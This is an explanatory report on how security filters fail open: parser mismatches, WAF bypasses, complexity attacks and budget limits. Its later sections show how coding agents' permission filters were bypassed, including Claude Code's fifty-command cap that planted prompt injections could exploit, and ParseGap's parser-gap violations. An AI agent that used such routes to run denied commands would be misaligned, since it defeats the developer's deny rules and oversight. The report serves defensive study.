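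One mismatch arose when a certificate request contained several site names. OpenSSL returned only the first, Internet Explorer trusted them all, and Firefox trusted only the last. Another arose when the label that marks a field as the site's name was encoded in an unusual way. Most software treated the field as unknown, but Internet Explorer recognized it as a name. Certificate authorities can't verify most of the information in a request, so they ignored fields they didn't recognize and could sign a name that nobody had checked.

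No single organization could fix this. For the mismatches over names, Kaminsky and colleagues said that the makers of cryptographic libraries would have to make changes, and that browser makers and certificate authorities might also have to settle on a policy and measure how exposed they were.

Android had a comparable flaw inside a single system. One component verified a package's signature and another installed its contents, using parsers written in different programming languages. If a package contained two files with the same name, one parser used the first and the other used the last, so Android could verify one file and install the other. Momot and colleagues report that the eventual fix included using the same parser for both steps.

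On the web, a request often passes through a front server, which forwards many users' requests one after another to a server behind it. If the two servers disagree about where one request ends and the next begins, an attacker can hide a second request inside the first. This attack, called request smuggling, first emerged in 2005, according to PortSwigger's *A new tool discovers novel HTTP request smuggling techniques*. In *T-Reqs*, Jabiyev, Sprecher and colleagues (2021) searched for such disagreements with a fuzzer that builds requests from a grammar, and found many new ones.

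*Gudifu* (Jabiyev, Gavazzi and colleagues, 2024) later extended the search to the entire request and used partial knowledge of the servers' internals to guide it, which exposed significantly more discrepancies. Kallus, Anantharaman and colleagues (2024) argue in *The HTTP Garden* that testing only the front servers misses some flaws, because evidence suggests that the most significant anomalies occur in the servers behind them.

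The usual fix has been to patch each server when someone finds a mismatch. PortSwigger's *HTTP/1.1 must die* argues that six years of such patches show they will never end the problem, because the flaw is in HTTP/1.1 itself, a version of the web's protocol in which small server bugs often have severe consequences. It recommends moving to HTTP/2 or later. New findings from the research earned more than $200,000 in bug bounties within two weeks, which suggests that the patches had missed many flaws.

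### Five web application firewalls

A web application firewall (WAF) does nearly the same job as a permission filter. It reads each request before the website's own software does and blocks those that match its rules. *WAFFLED* (Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues, 2025) tested AWS WAF, Cloudflare, Google Cloud Armor, Microsoft Azure WAF and ModSecurity, all with default settings. Each firewall sat in front of small applications built with common web frameworks (the paper lists seven, but gives six for the main experiment).

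The firewalls' standard rules blocked these simple attacks in preliminary tests. The researchers used a modified version of the T-Reqs fuzzer to alter other parts of the request while leaving the attack unchanged. They counted a bypass only if the request passed the firewall and the application behind it parsed the request and recovered the attack intact.

The fuzzer generated 373,670 requests. Akhavani and colleagues reduced the successful ones to the smallest alterations that worked, which left 1,207 unique bypasses: 557 in JSON, 351 in multipart forms, which websites use for uploads, and 299 in XML. They counted each pairing of firewall and framework separately, so the total is larger than the number of distinct flaws and can't be divided by the number of requests to get a failure rate. They sorted the bypasses into 24 classes. Some involved disagreement about where one part of a form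 ends and the next begins. Others involved missing or damaged labels for the data format, stray characters around field names, or data outside the expected structure.

Four of the five firewalls had bypasses. The paper's abstract also lists AWS WAF among the products bypassed, but the detailed results show no bypass for it.

In the study by Akhavani and colleagues, most firewalls let malformed requests through because they couldn't parse them. The researchers didn't count these requests as bypasses, because web frameworks frequently reject malformed requests themselves. Had they counted them all, more than half of the altered requests could have qualified. These firewalls failed open, in effect relying on the application to refuse input they couldn't read. The researchers attribute the genuine bypasses mainly to firewalls that parsed a request incorrectly or skipped parsing because the input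 was too complex. Firewalls may also leave input unread because of limits on request size.

To see whether attackers could use these findings on real websites, the researchers looked at the password-reset pages of 100 popular sites and discarded about half as unsuitable, which left only about fifty. More than 90% of those accepted a form in either of two encodings, so an attacker can choose whichever one the firewall handles worse.

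Google classified the report as a Priority 1, Severity 2 vulnerability and paid a reward. Cloudflare confirmed the bypasses and said it was working on a fix. ModSecurity acknowledged all the bypasses reported to it. Microsoft acknowledged the bypasses in its default rule set at the time, which it was already replacing with a newer set that addresses them.

The researchers' fix is a normalizer for multipart forms, whose parser they generated directly from the grammar in the published standards. It rejects anything it can't parse. Otherwise, it writes a new request using only the necessary parts of the form. They tested it on 63 examples from the 12 classes of multipart bypass. It rejected 55 and rewrote 8, and Cloudflare's firewall then blocked all 8 rewritten requests.

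The normalizer also accepted every valid form in a set taken from three software projects' test suites. This only weakly supports the researchers' view that strict parsing would not significantly affect usability, because test suites aren't a sample of real traffic. The researchers decline to blame the vendors, who have to consider compatibility and individual customers' needs. They also cite AWS WAF's clean record as evidence for strict parsing, but they tested the products from the outside and so couldn't establish the reason for that record.

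### How the chance of a misreading grows

A toy model shows how complexity can make a misreading more likely. If a filter has probability p of misreading each quotation, expansion or nested command in an input, independently of the others, then it reads n such constructs correctly with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that it misreads at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which rises with n.

If a filter has a 1% chance (p) of misreading each construct, independently of the others, it will misread at least one in 4.9% of inputs with 5 constructs and 39.5% of inputs with 50. The chance passes one half at 69 constructs. Reducing p to 0.1% lowers the figure for 50 constructs to 4.9%, so a tenfold increase in the number of constructs cancels out a tenfold reduction in p.

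The model assumes that misreadings are independent, which is unlikely because a filter that misreads a construct once will usually misread it every time. If all 50 constructs are of one kind, and the filter reads that kind either always correctly or always wrongly, the chance of a misreading is only 1%. If no input ever contained more than one misreading, the chance would be 50%. Without assuming independence, the chance could be anywhere from 1% to 50%. The chance of failing open is lower than the chance of a misreading, because some misreadings don't change the filter's decision and others make it stricter.

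Adversaries choose their inputs deliberately, so one who has found a construct that the filter reliably misreads can use it every time, even in a short input. Akhavani and colleagues explain their counting with an example in which a single inserted character is enough.

Against an adversary, it makes more sense to count the kinds of construct in the whole language. Suppose the filter's developers have a 1% chance of mishandling each kind, again independently. By the same formula, the filter has a 4.9% chance of containing at least one flaw if the language has 5 kinds, and a 39.5% chance if it has 50. Accepting fewer kinds of construct may remove such a flaw, but limiting the length of commands does not.

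### Should a parser be liberal in what it accepts?

Many of these disagreements follow from the robustness principle, advice from the early years of the Internet to be conservative in what you send and "be liberal in what you accept." This helps programs by different authors work together despite small errors on either side. The principle also leaves room for change, which is why Handley and colleagues would clear an unexpected reserved bit and let the packet through.

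Momot and colleagues argue that the principle has led developers to write vulnerable programs for decades. A standard assigns no meaning to invalid input, so each program that tolerates such input has to interpret it, and two programs may interpret it differently. The researchers blame this tolerance for making PDF and Flash files popular with attackers. Programs that open these files try to correct faulty ones, and a separate checker can't tell harmless faults from those that are part of an attack.

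They want programs to define exactly which inputs are valid and to reject any input with an invalid part, instead of dropping that part and continuing. If a program has to support a client that sends faulty input, its maintainers should add that input to the specification, where everyone can see what the program accepts and reviewers can judge whether it is safe.

The criticism is convincing for a filter, but it doesn't rule out all leniency. Clearing a reserved bit is lenient, but the normalizer does it before other programs read the packet, so they all receive the same corrected version. Leniency is dangerous when a filter guesses what faulty input means and then forwards the original, because the next program may guess differently.

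Strict parsing doesn't guarantee safety either. When one of the monitors that Ptacek and Newsham studied rejected a packet, the packet still reached its target uninspected. Strict parsing protects the program behind a filter only if the filter also blocks what it rejects. Even then, following the standard exactly may not be enough, because the standard may permit two readings of the same input. For example, two JSON parsers can both comply with the JSON standard but interpret a repeated name differently. A filter has to reject such ambiguous inputs even where the standard allows them.

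## What happens when an input costs more to check than the filter can afford?

A filter that parses commands exactly as the shell does can still fail, because an adversary can choose an input that takes more checking than the filter's limit allows. The outcome then depends on how the designers set the filter to treat an unfinished check. Some widely used filters let the unread part of the input through by default.

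### How far a million steps go

Suppose a filter may spend one million steps on each input. If checking takes 100 steps per character, the budget runs out at 10,000 characters. If the cost is the square of the length, because the filter compares every character with every other, the budget runs out at 1,000. If each extra character doubles the cost, it runs out at 20. A larger budget helps these filters very unequally:

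| Steps needed for n characters | Length that exhausts 1 million steps | 2 million steps | 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100n | 10,000 | 20,000 | 10,000,000 |
| n² | 1,000 | 1,415 | 31,623 |
| 2ⁿ | 20 | 21 | 30 |

If a filter's work doubles with each added character, a thousandfold increase in its budget lets it check only about ten more characters. A computer a thousand times faster would give the same gain.

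Tests on short inputs won't reveal the problem. At ten characters, the linear filter in the table needs 1,000 steps, the quadratic one 100 and the doubling one 1,024, so the quadratic filter looks fastest and the doubling one looks about as fast as the linear one. Tests on ordinary traffic can also mislead, because they measure average work, and rare slow inputs add very little to the average. An adversary can send the slowest input every time, so the relevant figure under attack is the worst case, which is the most work that any input of a given length can cause. A complexity attack exploits the gap between average and worst-case work.

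### Too many items in one bucket

Crosby and Wallach (2003), in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, measured how wide that gap can be. They attacked hash tables, which programs use to store items and find them quickly. A hash function assigns each item to a numbered bucket, and the program checks whether a new item is a duplicate by comparing it with the items already in its bucket. This takes only a few comparisons when the items are spread over many buckets. If every item lands in the same bucket, the program has to compare each new item with all the earlier ones, which takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons in total for n items.

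Items almost never all land in the same bucket by accident. With b buckets, the chance that n random items do so is (1/b)ⁿ⁻¹, which is one in 10²⁷ for ten items and 1,000 buckets. But many programs used simple hash functions that anyone could read in the source code, so an attacker could work out in advance which items would collide.

Crosby and Wallach used about an hour of computing time to find such items for two versions of the programming language Perl. They then loaded each set, about 90,000 strings, into a table in both versions. Perl 5.6.1 took 6,506 seconds, nearly two hours, to load the strings aimed at it, but less than two seconds to load those aimed at Perl 5.8.0, which used a different hash function. Perl 5.8.0 was likewise slow only on the strings aimed at it. The sets were the same size, so the difference came from the choice of strings.

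They also attacked Bro, an intrusion detection system. Bro normally processed about 1,200 connection requests per second on their test machine, but only 24 per second when they sent packets chosen to slow it down. The more effective of their two attack sequences made Bro miss 71% of incoming packets at 16 kilobits per second, less than a dial-up modem could carry. The operating system queued packets while Bro fell behind and discarded new ones once the queue was full. Because Bro was a passive monitor, the traffic it missed still reached its destination.

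The test was artificial in that Bro was tracking only port scans and the researchers had cut one of its timeouts from five minutes to 30 seconds to save time. Other programs slowed down less than Bro and Perl. Squid, which stores copies of web pages, took 14.57 minutes to load the chosen addresses and 10.55 minutes to load random ones.

Crosby and Wallach favor universal hashing as the remedy. The program picks its hash function at random from a large family each time it starts. This removes the predictable worst case, because an attacker can't know which items will collide. The slowdown was modest in their benchmark on data too large for the processor's fast memory, where one such function handled 33 megabytes per second, compared with 50 for the crudest alternative.

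### Backtracking

Many filters look for attacks with regular expressions, which are text patterns that can also take too long to check. A common type of engine matches these patterns by trial and error. When part of a pattern can match any amount of text, the engine tries one amount, usually starting with as much as possible, and moves on to the next part. If a later part fails to match, the engine backtracks, which means it returns to its latest choice and tries a different one.

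The work depends on how many ways the text can be divided among the flexible parts. Three such parts can share 20 characters in 231 ways, counting those that leave a part empty, and 200 characters in 20,301 ways. Some patterns allow any number of pieces of any length. Each of the n − 1 gaps between characters can then be a boundary or not, which gives 2ⁿ⁻¹ divisions, so each added character doubles the work, as the last row of the table shows.

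An engine can stop when it finds a match, but it has to try every way of dividing the text before it can report no match. Graham-Cumming (2019), in *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*, counted the steps for one small pattern. The engine took 23 steps to match a text of three characters and 555 to match one of 22, but 4,067 to find no match in a text of 20. This is a problem for a filter that searches for attacks, because most of what it reads is harmless and shouldn't match.

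### An intrusion detector that missed 300 attacks out of 300

*Backtracking Algorithmic Complexity Attacks Against a NIDS* (Smith, Estan and Jha, 2006) describes an attack that exploits backtracking in Snort, a popular intrusion detection system. A Snort rule lists conditions that a packet must meet, and some of them apply only after the point where the previous condition matched. If a condition matches in several places, Snort may have to try the rest of the rule from each one. Three conditions that each match in ten places can produce 1,000 combinations, and 100 places each can produce a million.

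About 8% of the more than 3,800 rules in the set were vulnerable to this attack to some degree. In the worst case, attacking a rule for email traffic made Snort about 1.5 million times slower than its average for all traffic, or 233,000 times slower than its average for email. Snort also joins related packets before checking them. Doubling the text this way made the check almost 16 times slower, which fits a running time that grows with the fourth power of the text's length.

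On a live network with ordinary background traffic, the researchers started 300 intrusions over five minutes, all of a type that Snort normally recognizes. Snort detected all 300 when nothing slowed it down. It detected about 220 when the researchers added 0.4 kilobits per second of traffic designed to slow it down, 6 at 1.6 kilobits per second, and none at 4.0. The only signs of trouble were a busy processor and an occasional port-scan warning, so an administrator watching for alerts would have seen little wrong.

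Smith and colleagues fixed the problem without changing Snort's rules. They used memoization, making Snort record which conditions it had tried from which positions so that it wouldn't repeat a check that had already failed to produce a match. For a packet of n bytes, this reduces the worst case from nᵏ, where k is the number of conditions that can cause backtracking, to about n² multiplied by the number of conditions. With some further optimizations, the repaired Snort detected all 300 intrusions under the attacks that had hidden every one before, and its memory use rose by less than 0.1%. Snort's developers adopted the fix, and the public vulnerability record, GCVE (2007), lists versions before 2.6.1 as affected.

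### Matching in linear time

In 1968, Ken Thompson published a way to match regular expressions without backtracking. As Graham-Cumming explains, a matching engine that uses this method follows all possible guesses at once. It keeps a set of the places in the pattern that it could have reached, and updates the set each time it reads a character. If several guesses lead to the same place, the set contains that place only once.

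Matching a pattern with m places therefore takes work proportional to at most m for each character, and at most m × n for a text of n characters. With 50 places and 10,000 characters, that is on the order of 500,000 steps, whatever the text contains. RE2 and Rust's standard regex engine both guarantee this kind of limit, but only for regular expressions in the strict sense, which excludes some features that more powerful engines offer.

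An engine can go further and convert the pattern into a deterministic finite automaton, which takes one step per character but may use much more memory. Smith and colleagues warn that combining many rules into one such automaton can require exponentially many states. Some systems save memory by creating states only when they need them, but an attacker might be able to force them to create a new state for every byte.

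Better algorithms move the limit much further out, but, as with nested brackets, some inputs will still exceed it.

### What an unfinished search reports

A cap can be harmless. Crosby and Wallach describe a cache for DNS, the system that translates site names into network addresses. Dan Bernstein, who wrote the cache, anticipated a flood of colliding names, so the program stops searching a bucket after 100 entries and treats the name as not stored. At worst, it looks up an address it already had.

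The same shortcut is dangerous in a filter that searches for something forbidden. A search that stops early has usually found nothing, just like a completed search of a harmless input. If the code can return only "match" or "no match", it will probably report both as "no match". This is safe for an allow rule, because the filter withholds approval, but a deny rule lets the input through. To fail closed, a filter has to treat an unfinished check as a match for deny rules and as no match for allow rules.

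The size of a filter's budget therefore matters less for safety than what the filter does when the budget runs out. A firewall that reads up to 8 KB and refuses anything longer never forwards an unread byte, whereas one that reads 12 MB and forwards the rest unread can miss an attack that starts just past the limit, and an adversary who knows the limit can place one there.

Inspecting more of each input can produce more false positives, as Cloudflare found in December 2025. Its firewall inspected at most 128 KB of a request body, and less on cheaper plans. A serious vulnerability had just appeared in React, a popular toolkit for building websites, whose requests can by default be as large as 1 MB. Cloudflare's *Increased WAF payload limit for all plans* (2025) announced that the firewall would now inspect that much. False positives then surged on paid plans, presumably because longer texts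 contain more chance matches, so *Updating the WAF maximum payload values* (2025) returned the limits to 8 KB on the Professional and Business plans and 128 KB on Enterprise, unless a customer asks for more. Free plans had no such surge and kept the 1 MB limit.

### Settings for oversized requests

AWS WAF, Amazon's web application firewall, lets customers choose how it handles requests that exceed its inspection limits. According to AWS, it can inspect only the first 8 KB of a request body when it protects an Application Load Balancer, which distributes traffic among a site's servers. For CloudFront, Amazon's content delivery network, and several other services, the limit is 16 KB, and customers can raise it to 64 KB for an extra charge. The firewall also inspects at most 200 headers. If it allows a request, AWS forwards all of it, including the parts the firewall didn't inspect.

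Each rule that inspects a body, headers or cookies has one of three settings for oversized content:

- *Continue* applies the rule to the part within the limit.
- *Match* treats the request as matching the rule, without inspecting it.
- *No match* treats the request as not matching and goes on to the other rules.

Someone who writes a rule in the web console has to choose one of these options. Outside the console, for example in an automated setup, the default is Continue. With that setting, a rule meant to block attacks fails open if the attack is in the unread part and no other rule stops the request.

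None of these settings is safe for every rule. Match fails closed in a blocking rule, because the firewall blocks every oversized request, but in an allowing rule it approves those requests without inspecting them. AWS therefore advises customers to use Match in blocking rules and No match in allowing rules when everything else is blocked by default. If a site needs to accept some large requests, AWS suggests explicitly allowing only those and blocking the rest, and notes that the firewall can't fully inspect the large requests it allows.

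A filter can also miss part of an input because it starts inspecting before enough of it has arrived. HTTP/2 can deliver a request's body in several pieces, and AWS's *CVE-2026-13762 and CVE-2026-13763* (2026) disclosed that a specially built HTTP/2 request could leave part of its body uninspected. AWS fixed the problem in CloudFront, but customers with a load balancer have to change a setting so that the firewall waits for enough of the body. AWS recommends waiting for most uses, but the default is still to inspect immediately. The default suits applications where the server starts to answer before the client has finished sending, because waiting might cause them to time out.

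ModSecurity, an open-source firewall, has a stricter default and rejects any request whose body exceeds the limit (ModSecurity, *Have you ever wondered what exactly the request body limits mean*, 2026). The alternative setting, ProcessPartial, inspects the body up to the limit and ignores the rest. According to the project's documentation, this isn't ideal because attackers may use it to evade inspection. ProcessPartial exists mainly for administrators who want to observe traffic without interfering.

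ModSecurity's recommended configuration also limits JSON nesting to 512 levels and the number of arguments to 1,000, and it denies requests that the firewall can't fully parse. It caps the work of the regular-expression engine as well. When a search hits that cap, ModSecurity sets an error flag, which distinguishes the unfinished search from one that found nothing. A separate rule denies any request that has an error flag.

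Even this configuration has exceptions. It starts in a detection-only mode, which blocks nothing and automatically switches the body limit to ProcessPartial. When it checks a website's responses for leaked data, it inspects only the first 512 KB of each and lets the rest through. According to a comment in the file, this is "somewhat less secure" but doesn't break legitimate pages.

Suricata, a network monitor that can also block traffic, handles memory limits in a similar way. Suricata's *Exception Policies* lists a separate setting for each limit and for parser errors. Suricata 6 ignored these events by default. Since version 7.0, the default in blocking mode is to drop the traffic in most such cases.

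| Budget | Default limit | Default result when the input exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| AWS WAF, body sent to a load balancer | 8 KB | Applies each rule to the first 8 KB (outside the console) |
| AWS WAF, body sent to CloudFront | 16 KB | Applies each rule to the first 16 KB (outside the console) |
| ModSecurity, whole request body | 12.5 MB | Rejects the request |
| ModSecurity, body without uploaded files | 128 KB | Rejects the request |
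| ModSecurity, response body | 512 KB | Inspects the first 512 KB and lets the rest through |
| Suricata, memory for tracking connections | Set in the configuration | Drops the traffic in blocking mode, ignores the event in detection mode |

### A filter that stopped the service

A filter with no effective limit on processing time can do as much damage as one that stops checking too early. On July 2, 2019, a Cloudflare engineer released a small change to the firewall's rules for detecting malicious scripts in web requests. One rule contained a regular expression that backtracked enormously. The change reached Cloudflare's servers around the world within seconds and, without any attack, used up the capacity of the processors that handled web traffic. Graham-Cumming reports that Cloudflare lost 80% of its traffic and that visitors to its customers' sites saw error pages for 27 minutes.

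Cloudflare had released the new rule in a simulation mode, which records what a rule would have done without blocking anything, but the firewall still had to run the rule. A safeguard against excessive processor use would have helped, but engineers had removed it by mistake some weeks earlier while trying to reduce the firewall's processor use. The test suite checked whether the rules blocked attacks and admitted legitimate requests, but not how much processing they required. Graham-Cumming lists 11 contributing causes, including a procedure that let routine rule changes go out worldwide without a gradual release.

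Cloudflare ended the outage by switching the firewall off everywhere at 14:07, and didn't switch it back on until 14:52. The firewall had in effect been refusing almost everything, and for those 45 minutes it checked nothing, although Cloudflare's other protections kept running. Operators under pressure are likely to do the same whenever a filter blocks the service it is supposed to protect. Limiting the resources each check can use makes them less likely to face that choice.

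Cloudflare restored the safeguard, checked all 3,868 of its managed rules for similar patterns, and planned to add performance measurements to its tests. It also decided to move to RE2 or the Rust regex engine, either of which would prevent this kind of backtracking.

A later outage led Cloudflare to choose to fail open for one type of error. While raising the body limit in December 2025, its engineers turned off an internal testing tool that couldn't handle the larger size, which exposed an old bug. According to Cloudflare (2025), the failure affected about 28% of its web traffic for about 25 minutes. The company now plans for its systems to return to a known good state or pass traffic without scoring it when a configuration file is corrupt or out of range. Some services will probably let customers choose between failing open and failing closed.

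That is a defensible choice for a faulty configuration file, which can take down every customer's site at once and which an outsider normally can't cause. It is much harder to defend for an input that exhausts a budget, because the sender controls the input. Refusing such an input also does less harm, provided that each input has its own budget. When a permission filter denies a command it can't finish checking, it blocks only that command, and the agent can propose a simpler one. If many inputs share a budget, as they did on Bro's server, a single sender can use it up for everyone.

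### Name the result in advance

Designers should therefore specify, before the filter goes into use, what it does when it reaches any timeout, size cap or depth cap, or when its parser returns an error. The same applies to less obvious limits, such as a coding agent's cap on the number of commands it checks, or the amount of text a language model can read when it acts as the judge.

A named result needs checking too, because reaching one limit can trigger the policy for a different condition. If Suricata drops a single packet after reaching a memory limit, the packets that follow may look like part of a connection it joined halfway through, which triggers a different policy. Suricata logs which policy it applied to a connection and why, so administrators can see how often each limit takes effect. Developers can also build a version that simulates a parser error at a chosen point or a full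 memory pool at a chosen packet, then watch how it handles the traffic.

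## What happened when one coding agent capped the number of commands it would check?

In the spring of 2026, Claude Code's permission filter checked at most fifty commands in one shell line. If a line held more, the filter stopped checking them one by one and asked the user to approve the line. A command that a deny rule should have blocked could then run if a person or an automatic setting approved the line.

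The security firm Adversa found the limit after Claude Code's source code leaked, according to SC Media's *Claude Code vulnerable to prompt injection due to subcommand limit*. The leak revealed how the software around the model works, but not the model's weights, its training data or customers' data.

### A limit designed for people

Claude Code analyzed each command in a line separately, which reportedly froze the interface on long lines. Claw Times, a news site, traces the limit on how many commands it would check to an internal Anthropic ticket, and Cyber Security News' *Critical Claude Code Flaw Silently Bypasses Developer-Configured Security Rules* also describes the limit as a performance optimization. Both accounts rely on Adversa's reading of the leaked code, not a public statement by Anthropic.

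A cap of fifty commands seemed safe. According to The Slop News, a comment in the code described it as "a generous allowance", and Adversa told The Register, a technology news site, that the assumption behind it "was correct for human-authored commands." People rarely type fifty commands on one line. If they need that many, they usually save them in a script and run the script, which the filter counts as a single command.

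A language model can write a line of a hundred commands as easily as a line of five. It may have a practical reason to do so, since combining many small steps into one tool call reduces the number of trips back to the model. The greater problem is that anyone who can influence the model can influence the length of its commands. Adversa was concerned that instructions planted in a project's files could lead the model to write more commands than the limit.

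A cap on commands doesn't have to weaken protection. According to Anthropic's documentation, when a developer approves a line of several commands and chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code saves a separate allow rule for each command that needed approval, up to five rules. Any command left without a rule will need approval next time, so exceeding this limit only leads to an extra prompt. Exceeding the limit of fifty, however, could leave the developer without the protection of a deny rule.

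### Did the filter fail open?

When a long line contained a denied command, the filter failed open because it asked for approval, which was more permissive than the policy. This also met MITRE's narrower definition of failing open, because the fallback was deliberate and the software could have refused instead.

The word "silently" in the Cyber Security News headline is misleading, though, because the article describes a permission prompt. The prompt reportedly included a notice that the command was too complex to check, so a developer who read it had a good reason to refuse.

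But the prompt appeared only for lines with many commands, which are also the hardest for a person to read. People therefore had to review the text that the filter skipped because checking it took too many resources. Anthropic has since made several changes that help. Version 2.1.113, from April 17, shows certain multi-line commands in full in the transcript, which Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) describes as closing a way to spoof the interface. Since August, according to Anthropic (2026), prompts have left out the "don't ask again" option if they can't display everything it would cover. Since October 30, users can no longer approve a call from the list of recently blocked calls unless they can read all of it. These changes make careful reading possible, but a developer can still approve a long command without reading it.

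Nobody reads the prompt in an unattended run, such as an automated build. IT Brief New Zealand's *Claude Code flaw leaves deny rules vulnerable in long workflows* (2026) reported that many production environments rely on automatic approvals and non-interactive modes. Gidi Cohen, head of the security company Bonfy.AI, told the outlet that automatic approvals or tired users turn a supposed block into "a soft suggestion". Cohen's reasoning is correct for any run that approves prompts automatically, though Bonfy.AI has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

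According to Claude Code's documentation as of November, the default mode treats an unanswered permission prompt as a denial, so a deny that had weakened to an ask would still block the command in an unattended run.

The cap is dangerous in bypassPermissions mode, where Claude Code skips permission prompts. Anthropic recommends this mode only for isolated environments, such as containers. Claude Code checks deny rules before it applies the mode, so they normally still work. But if the cap replaced a denial with a permission prompt, Claude Code would skip the prompt and run the command.

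The default for unattended runs has also changed. On September 29, Anthropic made non-interactive runs start in auto mode, in which a classifier judges actions, if they used a third-party provider or had telemetry off. On October 16, it returned those runs to the default mode. A team that relies on unanswered prompts being treated as denials is therefore safer setting that behavior explicitly, with options Anthropic added in September and November.

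### Which version repaired it?

When the flaw became public, Anthropic already had an internal fix based on tree-sitter, a parsing library, but SC Media reported that public versions did not yet include it. VPN Central's *Critical Claude Code flaw could bypass deny rules with long command chains* reports that version 2.1.90, which Anthropic released on April 1, fixed the flaw, and cites the official release notes. The Slop News reported that Adversa's researchers also thought 2.1.90 had fixed it without an announcement.

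The release note is weaker evidence than this suggests. In the entry for 2.1.90, Anthropic lists a repair of "parse-fail fallback deny-rule degradation", meaning that a deny rule could weaken when the parser failed and the software used its fallback. The entry lists this repair among changes to the PowerShell tool, which runs commands in Microsoft's PowerShell instead of Bash, although it sounds like the flaw Adversa found. Anthropic had introduced that tool only six days earlier, as an optional preview for Windows. The condition is also different, since a parser can fail on a short command and succeed on a line of sixty commands. NewReleases' *anthropics/claude-code v2.1.90* carried a copy with the same wording about ten hours after the release, so Anthropic did not narrow the entry afterwards.

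The notes for the next releases, up to 2.1.114 on April 18, don't mention the limit of fifty. The visible entries for July to November 10 don't either, although Anthropic collapses the long lists of bug fixes in that period. Press reports disagree on the timing of a repair. On April 9, eight days after 2.1.90 came out, IT Brief New Zealand quoted Yagub Rahimov, the head of Polygraf AI, on attackers who exploit the gap between "a working mitigation and a shipped public build." Rahimov may not have known about an unannounced repair, or there may not have been one yet.

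The current documentation is indirect evidence of a repair. According to it, deny rules apply even to commands nested inside other commands or loops, and it mentions no maximum number of commands. But documentation describes how software is meant to work, and developers who wrote deny rules in March also expected them to cover the whole line. The evidence best fits a repair of the Bash tool in version 2.1.90 or soon afterwards, but none of these notes specifies which version contains it.

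### Other denials that became prompts

The cap was not the only part of Claude Code that could weaken a denial in this way. Anthropic repaired two more cases within ten days of releasing 2.1.90, and Anthropic changed another in November:

| Release | What could turn a denial into a prompt | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1.90, April 1 | The parser could not read the command | PowerShell tool |
| 2.1.98, April 9 | A line of piped commands also changed directory | Bash tool |
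| 2.1.101, April 10 | A user's hook returned "ask" | Calls that the hook inspected |
| November 6 | An ask rule set for the session named the exact command, and a broader deny rule covered it | Bash and PowerShell tools |

None of these cases needed a long input. The release notes rarely explain the cause, but each result fits a filter that accepted one check's "ask" as final before applying the deny rules. The April 10 entry is the clearest, because it states that a hook could downgrade a deny into a prompt. This means a check that a user had added could make the filter more permissive.

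Version 2.1.98 also fixed a flaw one step later in the process. In auto mode and bypassPermissions mode, Bash lines with several commands had skipped prompts that Claude Code was supposed to force, including those required by users' own ask rules. Anthropic doesn't connect this flaw with the weakened denials, and the two may never have affected the same command. Still, a filter with both kinds of flaw could turn a deny into an ask and then the ask into permission. Developers may give the first kind low priority because a prompt still protects the user, but that is true only if every later step preserves the prompt.

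### Checking deny rules before counting

A filter can limit detailed analysis without weakening its deny rules if it checks those rules first. Detailed analysis has to work out things like whether a command only reads files and where its output goes. Checking a deny rule for a program takes far less computation, because the filter only compares the command's text with a pattern.

If detailed analysis takes 20 milliseconds per command, fifty commands take one second and 500 take ten, long enough for an interface to seem frozen. But comparing 500 commands with 100 deny rules requires 50,000 short text comparisons, which a modern computer can finish in a fraction of a second. Finding the commands takes no extra work, because the filter must already have separated them to determine that a line holds more than fifty.

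In the safer order, the filter first checks every command against the deny rules and refuses the line if any command matches. It then counts the commands and asks the user if there are more than fifty. This changes the outcome only for lines of more than fifty commands that include a denied one, which the filter now blocks instead of asking the user about. Harmless lines cause no extra interruptions, as long as the deny rules match only what their author intended.

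Adversa suggested that a simple code change would address the flaw, SC Media reported. One such change would be to return "deny" instead of "ask" for every line above the limit. That would enforce the deny rules, but it would also block long lines that contain nothing forbidden. A faster parser would allow a higher limit, but the agent would still need a rule for lines above it.

A filter that checks every command can still miss a forbidden one if it doesn't recognize some of the forms a command can take. According to Anthropic, until version 2.1.113, Bash deny rules did not match a command run through certain other programs, such as `sudo`, which runs a command with an administrator's rights. Anthropic now warns that a deny rule covers the form of a command the model usually writes and is not a security boundary around the program.

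Comparisons that take little compute can also match commands they shouldn't. On September 3, Anthropic withdrew a change that had applied rules against reading certain files to the arguments of Bash commands. In a project with a rule covering folders named "build", the change had blocked the ordinary command `npm run build`, where "build" is the name of a task. Twelve days later, Anthropic withdrew another change, which had checked file rules on Bash lines that the filter could not analyze. That change had denied some ordinary build commands, which now lead to a prompt again.

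For those lines, Anthropic has knowingly let the filter ask the user for permission even though a deny rule might apply. Rules about files are harder to check quickly than rules about programs, because the filter has to work out which words in a command refer to files. Quickly comparing every command with the deny rules is therefore most reliable when the rule names a program and the filter has already separated the commands correctly.

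## How often do coding agents approve one thing and run another?

In the broadest test so far, all eight coding agents approved some commands that then did something the policy forbade. Researchers who look for such failures find many, but they are much rarer among the commands agents run in ordinary work.

*ParseGap*, from November 2026, tested OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Mistral Vibe, OpenCode, Cline, Continue and Roo Code. It did not test Claude Code, and it excluded closed-source tools whose terms forbid automated benchmarking.

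### Comparing verdicts with effects

In all eight agents, the checker and the shell parse the command text separately. *ParseGap* gives each test command to the vendor's unmodified checker and separately runs it in Bash, inside a container with no network connection. Monitors record which programs start and which files change. The study counts a violation when the checker allows a command whose recorded effects break the policy.

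Some strange-looking commands do nothing forbidden when Bash runs them, so a filter that allows them has made no mistake. The study excluded such commands by judging each one by its effects, and kept the 4,174 of about 4,550 attack commands that had a forbidden effect.

The main, read-only policy allowed 18 programs for inspecting files and the system, six read-only Git commands, and restricted forms of two other programs. The agent was not supposed to change any file or start any other program.

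Only outright approvals count as violations, so the weakened denials in Claude Code, which ended in a prompt, would not have counted here.

### Parsing, program behavior and confinement

*ParseGap* sorts violations by the boundary where approval and execution differ: parsing, the behavior of the permitted program, or confinement. A single command can cross more than one.

At the parsing boundary, the checker and Bash split the same text into different commands or words. For one kind of input, tree-sitter-bash, an open-source parser that several agents use, treats a second command as part of the first command's arguments. Mistral Vibe has a denylist, special checks for 15 programs, and a check for paths outside the project, but none of them applied to the second command, because the parser hadn't listed it. Gemini CLI's high-priority deny rules failed for the same reason. Anthropic's internal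 fix for the fifty-command limit also used tree-sitter, but *ParseGap* did not test whether Claude Code has this defect.

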